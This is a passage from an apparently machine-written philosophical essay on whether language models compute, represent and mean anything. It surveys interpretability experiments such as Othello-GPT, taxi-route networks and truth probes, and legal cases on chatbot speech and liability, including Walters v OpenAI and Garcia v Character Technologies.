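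Chalmers's account also doesn't cover error. The calculator that shows 5 satisfies the conditionals for some automaton, whether or not anyone intended that one, so on his account nothing has gone wrong.

Others hold that computation requires content, as in Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". This requirement rules out rocks as computers and could settle whether a device computes AND or OR, but only if we can say what its states represent without first saying what they compute. Anyone who hoped to explain a machine's content by its computations would therefore be arguing in a circle. Harbecke and Shagrir, in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, see an advantage in linking content to computation. Many people infer that because computations depend only on form, content makes no difference to behaviour. That inference is weaker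 if content helps to determine which computation takes place. But Egan's point about the arm applies here too, because the wiring may explain what Harbecke and Shagrir attribute to content.

### Recent arguments about interpreters

*Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, a response to Neal Anderson and Piccinini, presents a milder version of the claim that computation depends on whoever describes it. It treats computation as a way of regarding physical systems. Even if every system performed every computation, we could still have principled reasons to prefer certain descriptions, so calling something a computer wouldn't be trivial. This is true in engineering, where a description that helps us repair a machine is better than one that doesn't. The argument is less helpful for minds, because whether someone is thinking about bats shouldn't depend on which description an engineer finds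 useful.

Anderson and Piccinini had proposed a stricter test in 2024. They require every physical state that counts as a 1 to be exactly as informative about the rest of the computation as the label "1" is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the test with a rock that warms up one degree at a time in the morning sun. If we label successive temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock seems to compute a simple alternation. It fails the test because its exact temperature reveals which 1 it has reached, and the label doesn't. Putnam's rock also fails, because its state at 12:02 reveals the minute as well as the letter A. The gate passes the test whichever voltage we call 1, so this test doesn't settle whether it computes AND or OR either.

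Scepticism can also come from the way scientists use models. Michael Kirchhoff argued in *The Idealized Mind* (2025) that computational models are idealisations and can't be literally true of real systems. Frances Egan maintains, in the exchange with Kirchhoff that includes *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, that some physical systems literally compute. But she separates computation from content. Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* sets out her view that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and that we attribute content for practical reasons. On this view, there could be a fact about which mathematical function a language model computes, while "this state is about bats" would be a gloss that helps us explain what the model does.

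Egan's position fits the gate and the adder well but is harder to apply to people. If the content of a zoologist's thoughts is also a gloss, someone must supply that gloss, and we then need to know what gives content to that person's thoughts.

### When a trained network gives a false answer

On Kripke's account, the designer's program sets the standard for whether a calculator's answers are correct. A language model has no comparable program, because training produced its weights and no document lists the answers it should give.

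Hardware malfunctions are easier to identify. If a damaged chip changes a number in a model's weights, engineers can compare its output with that of an undamaged copy, and the two may differ. But suppose every multiplication is correct and the model still prints "Bats are birds." If the weights themselves are the rule, the model followed the rule, and it always will as long as the chips work. We need a standard other than the weights to say that the model malfunctioned.

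The objective used in pre-training is one candidate. It penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that 70 of every 100 texts that raise the matter state that bats are blind, and that a single token decides the answer. If the model gives "blind" a probability of q, its average penalty is

−0.7 ln(q) − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.61, when q is 0.7. A model that gave the false answer a probability of only 0.05 would have an average penalty of about 2.11, so by this standard the more truthful model is defective.

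The training objective also scores the probabilities, not the token the software draws from them. If a model gives "reptiles" a probability of one in a thousand after "Bats are", it will print "Bats are reptiles" about once in a thousand attempts. That sentence is false, but no part has malfunctioned, because the network gave roughly the probabilities that training favours and the software drew at random, as its programmers intended.

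Judging the chatbot by the company's stated aims gives a more familiar result. If the company sells it as honest and helpful, printing "Bats are reptiles" in reply to a sincere question is a failure of the product. These aims are much less definite than a calculator's, however. The aim of giving the sum determines the correct display for every pair of numbers, but the aim of being helpful doesn't determine how much a child who asks about bats should be told about rabies. An engineer can also point to the cracked joint in the calculator, whereas the company may find nothing to repair in the chatbot, which can fail as a product without any identifiable part of its network having failed.

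Users have their own purposes. Someone writing a quiz may ask for a false statement about bats, and "Bats are birds" is then what they need. Someone else may ask why bats are blind. The reply that bats can see isn't the explanation they requested, but it would be odd to call it a malfunction. A request usually determines which answer is relevant, but it doesn't make a true answer a fault.

As with the model built to mislead people, the truth of the printed sentence doesn't depend on any of these standards. Whether a false sentence also counts as a malfunction depends on whose purpose we consider, usually the company's, since it made the product and promised something about it. The choice of purpose matters more for a teleosemantic account of states inside the network, because if their function came from the company's advertising, their content would be derived.

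Kripke's "quus" looks contrived for a calculator, but a similar problem often arises for trained networks. Suppose developers train a network on sums in which every number is below 57. Addition and quus fit the training equally well, and so do countless other rules. If the network then gives 5 for 68 + 57, as quus requires, the training examples don't establish that it broke its rule. The developers may say they wanted addition, but that is a fact about them rather than the network. Examining the network might reveal a general method of adding that went wrong at one step, which would support calling the 5 a mistake. It might instead reveal only a table of memorised answers, in which case there seems to be no fact about which rule the network was following for larger numbers.

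### The same weights from two languages

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's invented language English* raises the question for the whole model, because a model trained on English* would have the same weights as one trained on English. If the two models' words or states differ in meaning, their weights don't explain the difference.

A language with "wildly different" meanings might not be able to produce the same texts. People write "bat" near "cave" because bats live in caves, so if "bat" meant teapot, the other words and the facts would have to change to match. Putnam's Twin Earth is a more modest case and easier to accept. Before chemistry, its people could have written the same books about XYZ as we did about H2O. If we trained one model on each planet's books, in the same order and from the same random start, the two files of weights would be identical.

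Such cases support the claim that a model's weights alone don't determine what its words refer to, but it doesn't follow that the words refer to nothing. The beliefs of the people on the two planets don't settle which liquid they refer to either, yet few philosophers conclude that their words refer to nothing. If we deny meaning to the model because a duplicate could have meant something else, we have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to the people.

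Philosophers disagree about whether the two models perform the same computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, externalists about computation would count a state that stands for water and one that stands for XYZ as different computational states, while internalists would count them as the same. Egan would say both models compute one mathematical function. Her description seems more useful for language models, because an engineer who had checked one file would learn nothing new by checking the other.

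Suppose someone brings the Twin Earth file to Earth and runs it on a server here. A user asks in English what rivers contain, and the model prints "water". The model's training history connects the internal states behind the word with XYZ, but in the user's language "water" refers to H2O. Someone who thinks the conversation determines what the printed word refers to can say that it refers to H2O from the first reply. A teleosemanticist would probably say that the internal states still concern XYZ until further training or use gives them a new function. Dennett would compare that change to a coin tester's move to Panama. The two views are compatible if words and internal states get their meaning in different ways, and inspecting the server could not show that either is mistaken.

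## What has been found in the behaviour and inner workings of language models

Several positions on meaning and understanding depend on how a model produces its answers. Inspecting the model's inner workings can show this, but the answers alone can't, because very different machines can print the same words. Inspection can't show whether the word "water" in an answer refers to H2O or XYZ.

### A machine that looks up every reply

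In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation using a giant database of all possible exchanges. It finds the entry that matches what the user typed and prints the stored reply. If a user asks which mammals fly, it prints "Bats are mammals that can fly." Block offered the machine as a counterexample to the Turing test, because anyone who takes good conversation as proof of intelligence has to call this machine intelligent, even though it only looks up replies.

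Nobody could build it. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the database covers only strings of 20 tokens, about one longish sentence. It needs

50,000^20 ≈ 10^94 entries

The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10^14 entries. Most of these strings are gibberish, but excluding them would still leave too many to store. If only ten tokens made sense at each step, 10^20 strings would remain, a billion times the number of weights in a 100-billion-weight model.

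No real model is Block's machine. Millière and Buckner note that models memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity for this is limited, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A more careful sceptic claims only that models do well on questions close to their training examples and badly on the rest.

Both sides of the debate can cite the performance of current models. In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner report that leading models match or exceed people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming, and reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests. They also report that models that solve advanced mathematics problems can fail on variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Specific failures like this go out of date quickly, but a model can still answer correctly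 by relying on a shallow pattern in its training text, or answer wrongly for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, want people to distinguish what a system visibly does from claims about the capacities behind it. They cite ELIZA, an early chatbot whose users credited it with understanding and empathy because of superficial cues. Cappelen and Dever reply that this impression soon disappears with ELIZA but persists in conversation with a language model. Freire and colleagues answer that models can become less accurate as a conversation goes on, and that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. No conversation could refute that last point, which is a reason to examine the model's inner workings.

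### How to test for a representation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 a way to apply theories of representation to trained networks. Millière and Buckner describe tests of this kind, which look for three things:

- **Information.** A probe can read a feature from the network's activations.
- **Use.** Changing that information changes the output in a way that fits the feature.
- **Error.** When the network gets the feature wrong, its activations carry the wrong value, and correcting the value corrects the output.

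Because a verb agrees with its subject, a network should continue "The key to the cabinets" with "is". A simple probe uses the network's activation to predict whether the subject is singular or plural. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and classifies the subject as plural if the total is above zero. Researchers fit the weights to sentences whose subjects they have already labelled singular or plural, then test the probe on new sentences.

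Suppose, with only two numbers in each vector, that w = (1, −2) and that a network prints "are" after "The key to the cabinets". If h is (5, 2) at that point, then

w · h = 5 − 4 = 1

so the probe reports "plural", which is wrong. The researchers now subtract 0.4 × w from the activation, which becomes (4.6, 2.8), and

w · h = 4.6 − 5.6 = −1

The probe's output is now "singular". If the network also switches from "are" to "is", that is evidence that it produced "are" because its state had the wrong value.

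Erasing information about grammatical number makes models worse at subject-verb agreement, so by this test they use that information. Millière and Buckner also cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained models only on text where the subject and verb are next to each other. The models still chose the right verb form when many words separated the two. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun couldn't do that.

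A probe can mislead because a powerful one may compute the feature from information about the input that even an untrained network preserves. Researchers therefore try the same probe on an untrained network, and they change the activations to see whether the output changes as expected. Passing these checks does not determine what would make the network's state wrong. That standard has to come from elsewhere, such as the state's function.

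### A network that keeps track of a board

The best-known experiment of this kind is on Othello-GPT, a neural network. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of a board. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc.

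After training, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before. Memorising games can't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a network trained without the games that began with one particular opening move still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong about 47 percent of the time. The lowest error rates at any layer were:

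| | Untrained network | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe is more powerful than the linear one, but it did hardly better on the untrained network. So it wasn't working out the board by itself, and its better results on the trained network come from what Othello-GPT had learned.

To test whether the network uses the board information that the probe detects, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for instance from white to black. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed as errors. Across 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, reducing the average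 from 2.59 to 0.06, even though such boards could not have appeared in training.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network didn't store the board in a simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that it did, with each square represented as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the standpoint of the player about to move, rather than by colour. A linear probe for these categories was right up to 99.6 percent of the time, whereas one for colours reached 75 percent. If we write +1 for mine and −1 for yours, and +1 or −1 for whether black or white is to move, a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers. A linear probe computes only weighted sums, so it can't recover the colour from them. Adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours" altered the network's representation of the board as effectively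 as the earlier, more complicated method.

The obvious categories to look for, black and white, were the wrong ones. Anyone who searches inside a language model for a state about bats could also be looking for the wrong category, so a failed search may only mean that the model sorts animals in some other way.

Nanda and colleagues also noticed that late in a game the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. By then most squares are occupied and an empty one is likely to be legal, so a shortcut may be enough. Millière and Buckner report later research that found a "bag of heuristics" in Othello-GPT, a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined effect is usually right. This counts against the network having one tidy method for working out the board. It doesn't invalidate the intervention results, since an internal state can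 track a square and guide the next move even if many small rules produced it.

The original network was small and played only Othello. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned very similar features, which could be matched to the board without labelled examples with up to 99 percent accuracy. The result therefore extends beyond one network, though it still concerns a game in which the moves determine the state of the board.

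### Good directions and a bad map

Predicting legal moves can be a weak test of whether a model tracks the state of a game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in over 99 percent of positions.

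Vafa and colleagues applied stricter tests to networks that predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections connected by streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some noise, and a third from random walks. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal. But the networks often treated two routes differently when both led to the same intersection and had the same destination, even though any directions that can follow one such route can follow the other. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk network's directions, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. A map drawn from correct directions, with random errors added at the same rate, was far better.

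The weakness showed up in use when the networks had to handle detours. The network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99 percent of the time without detours, but only about two thirds of the time when the researchers replaced one turn in a hundred with another legal turn, and less than 10 percent of the time when they replaced one in ten.

In September 2026 Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, went back to these networks and examined their activations. They counted the intersections that they could identify correctly at least 90 percent of the time when the taxi was there:

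| Network trained on | Score for treating equivalent routes alike (Vafa and colleagues; perfect = 1) | Intersections identified (Beckmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 12.7% |
| Noisy shortest routes | 0.05 | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99.6% |

The random-walk network contains an accurate map, even though its implied map had looked so bad. For 89.2 percent of the legal moves they tested, Beckmann and colleagues could also read off which intersection comes next. They then edited the network's representation of its position so that a different final move would reach the destination. In 200 test cases, the network chose that move 93 percent of the time, compared with never without the edit and 8 percent of the time when they used the vector for a random intersection.

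The model has trouble keeping track of its position on the map. The vectors for more than 4,500 intersections share a space of 1,600 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to one another. The average angle between an intersection's vector and its nearest neighbour is 48.1 degrees (a cosine of 0.67), so a signal for one also registers for the other at about two thirds of its strength. The signal for the true position weakens far from the destination and late in a long ride, and the signal for a wrong intersection can then become stronger. Many of these errors are harmless because intersections that permit the same turns have similar vectors.

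Some of the illegal turns come close to meeting the test for error. In about a quarter of them, the network's state indicated an intersection where the taxi wasn't, and the next turn would often have been legal there. Removing the wrong signal cut the probability that the network gave to illegal turns by 55 percent. It is natural to call this a mistake about location. The result is very recent and comes from one group, but it shows that bad directions were not enough for Vafa and colleagues to infer a bad internal map. Their verdict on the networks trained on shortest routes still looks right.

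Information can be present in a network without any sign that the network uses it. For example, Beckmann and colleagues could predict latitude and longitude very accurately from the vectors for intersections, but they say they haven't shown that the network relies on this information.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other collaborators trained a network on the paths of planets, and it predicted those paths accurately. They then tested whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation, in which force falls with the square of the distance, so that a planet twice as far from its star is pulled a quarter as strongly. They gave the network a small amount of new data, examined how it extrapolated, and found that its predictions of force fitted a nonsensical law.

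*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the gravitational force failed to emerge even with training sets of 20 billion tokens, for reasons that remained unclear. It compares accurate prediction with Kepler's geometric description of orbits, which Newton's laws later explained. A network without the law of gravity lacks an explanation of why planets move as they do, which is a good reason to deny that it understands their motion. But some of its states may still track where the planets are, just as Kepler's thoughts were about planets even though he had no law of gravity.

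### Reading truth from a network

If a model has beliefs, some feature of its activations might mark the sentences it treats as true. Researchers have trained probes on true and false statements to find such a feature. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested popular probing methods on the negations of the same statements, and the probes did worse than chance.

A probe that ignores "not" can do worse than chance on negated statements. Suppose it labels 90 of 100 plain statements correctly, but gives "Bats cannot fly" the same label as "Bats can fly". Adding "not" reverses the correct label, so the probe is right about only 10 of the 100 negations. It has detected something that usually accompanies truth in the training examples. Millière and Buckner suggest that this might be the property of being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

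Herrmann and Levinstein proposed that a belief-like state should track the truth, be logically consistent, be readable in the same way across subjects and guide the model's output. They thought the methods of the time didn't meet this standard. Keeling and Street (2025) extended the doubt to degrees of belief. The probability of the next token measures the choice of words, not confidence in a claim. Asked whether bats can fly, a model could divide its probability among "Yes", "They can" and "Bats fly" without doubting that bats fly.

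These results undermine particular methods of detecting belief-like states in models. They don't show that models lack such states, just as the failure of the linear colour probe didn't show that Othello-GPT lacked an internal representation of the board.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks, Vafa and Mullainathan, 2025) takes its name from the story of Potemkin villages, painted fronts with nothing behind them. The researchers asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to recognise, produce or edit examples. The models usually defined a concept correctly but often failed to apply it. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it correctly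 answered that the words didn't rhyme.

The experiment rests on the idea that a teacher can judge from a few exam questions whether pupils understand a concept, because people misunderstand it in a limited number of familiar ways. For example, someone who can clearly explain the ABAB rhyme scheme almost never breaks it when trying to write a poem that follows it. If models go wrong in ways that people don't, correct answers to the same few questions are much weaker evidence that they understand the concept.

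The models tested are no longer the most capable, so we can infer little from their failure rate about the models of late 2026. The argument about exams doesn't depend on that rate. Defining a concept correctly and then misapplying it doesn't prove that a model understands nothing of the concept, since people can state a rule of grammar and break it in the next sentence. Rhyme is also an awkward example for a system that receives words as tokens rather than sounds, and recognising the failed rhyme afterwards is itself part of understanding the concept. The evidence against understanding would be strongest if a model defined "mammal", applied the word wrongly to familiar animals, and then gave conflicting judgements about its own examples.

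Research on reasoning suggests how a language model can have an ability and still answer wrongly. The argument "all flying animals are birds, all bats are flying animals, so all bats are birds" is valid, though its conclusion is false. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models can form a general mechanism for judging such arguments by their structure, but that what a model has learned about the world can override it. People are also more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the mechanism was overridden or never existed, but researchers can tell by examining the model's inner workings.

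### Words a model is ready to print

Most of these experiments used small networks with a single task. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported on large commercial models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to an activation h at one layer would alter the network's final activations, at that point in the text and at later ones. It averages the estimate over a thousand prompts:

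J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual step from final activations to tokens produces a ranked list of words. These are the words that the activation tends to make the model output at some point, whatever the context. J is averaged over prompts to remove effects that depend on a single prompt.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it counted to five. Partway through the network, the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and, as the count went on, "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the request nor the answer. In other cases, the lens indicated a bug in code the model was reading, or what a protein does when the prompt gave only its sequence. In the last few layers, the lens instead showed the token the model was about to print.

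When Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed these states, the model could still write fluently and parse text, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even in conversations that nobody interrupted, and removing the states that this training had introduced largely reversed the improvement. The states were chosen for their effect on words, so it is unsurprising that they can be put into words. More interestingly, they also affect what the model does when it prints none of those words, which is evidence that the model uses them.

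They compare these states to the "global workspace" in a neuroscientific theory, which holds that information becomes available for report and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. They don't claim that the model reproduces the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. They also call the lens imperfect because its basic form finds only concepts that match a single token.

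Anthropic was studying its own product, and it invited outside comments. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory, wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) after several exchanges with one of the researchers. Anthropic was still revising its report during those exchanges, partly in response to their questions. This is closer to scientific review than a company's reports usually get, but it isn't an independent replication of the experiments. The lens also works on open models, so others can attempt one.

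The lens labels each state with an English word, which limits what it can show about meaning. If it labelled a state "bats", we would learn that the state makes the model likely to print "bats", but not whether the state is about the animals or the word.

### What each position can take from the findings

Researchers could run the same tests on the sentence about bats. They might train a probe on other animals to distinguish mammals from birds and check how it classifies bats. They could then change the model's internal state so that the probe classified bats as birds, and ask the model whether bats lay eggs. If the model answered yes and stopped describing how bats feed their young on milk, it would have a state carrying information about the kind of animal that the model uses across different questions.

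A result like that would make it hard to defend Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view that a model has at most beliefs about correlations between tokens. Othello-GPT already counts against the general claim that training on sequences can produce nothing else. But the experiment would give the same result if the model's state were about what people write about bats rather than about bats themselves. It also wouldn't answer their deeper objection that vectors allow any number of interpretations.

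Teleosemantics gets the most support from the tests, because it requires a representation to carry information and guide behaviour. It also requires the representation to have a function. The taxi network's errors look like misrepresentation, but any city with the same street plan and labels would have produced the same network, so only the history of the data makes its map a map of Manhattan. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this because their account includes such a history, but these experiments don't show that the account extends from content to understanding.

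Supporters of conceptual role can point to the similar features that different models learned for Othello, and to states that a model uses in reasoning without printing the corresponding words. The misapplied definitions are a problem for them, because a word's role includes sorting examples as well as stating what follows from the word. A model that can define "mammal" but not sort examples correctly has learned only part of the role.

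Dennett and Frankish judge attributions of belief by how well they predict behaviour. Someone who saw GPT-4o explain the ABAB rhyme scheme and concluded that it understood the scheme would have wrongly expected its poem to rhyme that way. On this view, many such failures would weaken the case for attributing beliefs to a model, whatever probes found inside it.

Searle could accept all of these results. The man in his Chinese room could perform the edits on Othello-GPT by changing figures on paper, without knowing that they concerned a game. The edits do show that the board isn't merely the researchers' interpretation, because changing the model's record of it changes the moves whether or not anyone interprets that record. Searle would say that this is still a program running. Harnad would add that a text-only model has never had to tell a bat from a bird by looking. Defenders of phenomenal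 intentionality would ask whether the model has experiences, which none of these tests measures.

Externalists about public words don't need this evidence. They hold that "Bats are mammals that can fly" would still be an English sentence about bats even if every probe failed and the model gave wrong examples for every definition. For the same reason, they can't cite Othello-GPT or the Jacobian lens to support their claims about the words a model prints.

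## What follows for testimony, law and a machine's statements about itself

When a user asks a chatbot which mammals fly and it prints "Bats are mammals that can fly," the user ends up with a true belief. Externalists would say that the user read a true English sentence. Lederman and Mahowald would agree, and add that its words inherit their meaning from the people who wrote the training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the user read a meaningless string and learned something true anyway. Who is right makes little practical difference here, but it may matter more when the sentence is false and somebody wants to know who is responsible, or when the sentence is about the machine.

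### Learning from a sentence that nobody meant

Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how readers learn from a model's output by appealing to ersatz meaning, the kind a reader gives to a string by pretending that a speaker produced it. The reader then interprets the string like any other text, assuming that the writer is rational and cooperative, and using the question under discussion and general knowledge to work out what the writer meant. But they think that no one meant anything by a model's string, and that the reader should therefore choose whichever interpretation promises the most benefit, such as new knowledge.

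This explains how a reader settles on an interpretation, but not why the resulting belief is true. Someone who read ants' trails just as generously would mostly end up believing nonsense. Pretending that a model's strings are English often leads to true beliefs because training has made many of the strings true when read that way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this, since something can be reliable without speaking a language, as a thermometer is.

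On their view, a chatbot's output isn't testimony, and they leave open how people gain knowledge from it. They also ask whether a user who mistakes the output for a series of assertions loses the right to rely on it. An obvious answer to the first question is that we learn from a chatbot as we learn from an instrument. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in *Content Preservation* (1993) that we may believe an intelligible message that someone presents as true unless we have a reason not to, because intelligibility is a sign of a rational source. We don't trust a thermometer on that basis, but want evidence that it works. A language model produces intelligible sentences whether or not it is a rational source, so a user who doubts that it is one should also want a record of its accuracy.

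A record of accuracy covers only the subjects that somebody has tested. A thermometer that is accurate at 20 degrees is probably accurate at 21, but a model that answers 99 of 100 questions about mammals correctly may still invent the contents of a lawsuit.

Treating a chatbot as a witness can also mislead people about repetition. Suppose a user has no idea whether bats can see, and asks two people who are each right nine times in ten and make their mistakes independently. If both say yes, the odds that bats can see are

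9 × 9 = 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.988

If the user instead asks one model twice, and the model repeats any mistake it makes, the second answer adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.9.

Even if a model's words inherit their meaning, its output isn't necessarily testimony. Zoologists vouched for the claim that bats fly, so a model that repeats the claim may pass on their testimony. But a model can also combine words with inherited meanings into a meaningful claim that nobody has made before, so nobody has vouched for it.

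### Who asserts it

People already describe chatbots as speakers in everyday language. Freire and colleagues point out that the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" gives ChatGPT the role of an agent and can encourage readers to see it as a speaker with intentions.

Whether a chatbot asserts anything depends on what assertion requires. If a speaker has to believe the claim and intend to convey it, Cappelen and Dever will say chatbots qualify, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye will disagree. Frankish grants that chatbots have beliefs but thinks they only make moves in a chat game. If asserting something means accepting responsibility for it, as Brandom holds, current chatbots are poor candidates, since they have no money to pay damages and no reputation they need to protect.

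Perhaps somebody else accepts responsibility for what the machine says. Philip Nickel's *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013) uses the idea of proxy speech, in which law or convention makes one party answerable for words a machine produces. A tribunal in British Columbia reached a result of this kind in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told a grieving customer that customers could claim a reduced fare after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay.

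The idea suits that case because the airline put the chatbot on its website to inform customers about its own fares. It suits a general-purpose chatbot less well, since the developer hasn't authorised it to speak for the company about bats or most other things users ask about. A company's responsibility for what its chatbot says also doesn't prove that the company asserted it, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that only the dog inflicted.

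### An invented accusation in Georgia

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, the chatbot produced an invented summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the allegation was fabricated. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

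OpenAI argued in several ways that no one had made a factual statement to the public. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company suggested that "probabilistic" outputs can never really be factual assertions, and claimed that ChatGPT is "a private drafting tool" whose users are responsible for what it produces. The point about probability is weak, because readers of a newspaper that chose its accusations at random would still find accusations in it. Walters attacked the company's reliance on disclaimers, comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" (quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, 2025).

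On 19 May 2025 the court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025), the test under Georgia law is whether readers could reasonably understand a statement as "describing actual facts" about the person suing. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl had seen the warnings about errors, had met what the court called "flat-out fictional responses" before, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false.

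The court concluded that the output did not communicate a defamatory meaning. A philosopher would want to separate what the words meant from whether Riehl had reason to believe them. Riehl understood what the words accused Walters of, or he couldn't have checked them, but he lacked a reason to take the accusation as true. Lawyers can use "meaning" to cover both what a sentence says and whether it is presented as fact. The warnings, however, affected only how far Riehl should trust the output.

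The court therefore had to decide how a reasonable reader would take the words, but not what gave them their meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this method, because a reader who pretends that somebody made an accusation, and then believes it, will think worse of Walters whether or not the string has a literal meaning. The court also avoided asking what ChatGPT knew or intended. Its other two grounds concerned OpenAI's care in preventing errors and Walters's admission that he had suffered no actual damages. Any one of the three grounds would have ended the case, so the ruling is limited evidence of how courts will decide closer cases.

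Goldman observes that such lawsuits have no future if disclaimers are enough to defeat them. Tedone doubts that disclaimers will always be enough, because users may come to rely on chatbots whatever the warnings say. In July 2026, she still considered the question of who, if anyone, publishes a chatbot's statement to be one of the hardest open questions. An English court would also ask whether the statement caused serious harm, which is difficult to show when its only reader didn't believe it.

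### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's app, mostly ones playing characters from *Game of Thrones*. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbots' output is speech that users have a right to receive under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on that request on 21 May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Because the case was at an early stage, she had to take Garcia's allegations as true.

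Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' rights, noting that the chatbot has none of its own because it is not a "person". But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and she thought it had only offered comparisons with video game characters and people on social media. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech."

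Conway wrote that speech is expressive and communicates ideas, and that it has a message even when the message is unclear. One of the characters printed "I love you too", which plainly has a message, but Conway looked for a person behind the message. She relied on a question from Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) whether a human being has made an expressive choice to exclude a point of view if the owners of a social media site let a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought the app's output looked more like Barrett's example, and she was "not prepared" to call it speech at that stage.

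That is a question about where a message comes from. Neither the conventional meaning of the words nor a discovery that the model has states about love would answer it. Asking it is also hard to reconcile with her ruling on users' rights. If people have a right to receive ideas, it isn't obvious why an idea should count only when a person chose to express it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, also finds the defendants' position odd, because they relied on their users' rights without claiming to be the publishers.

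The question of meaning came up again when the judge considered whether the app was a product. American courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, so she allowed the product claims only as far as they arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of an age check and the characters' human mannerisms. The distinction between an app's defects and its words is useful, but applying it can still involve meaning. Another alleged defect was that users couldn't exclude indecent content, and a filter for indecency has to sort sentences largely by what they mean.

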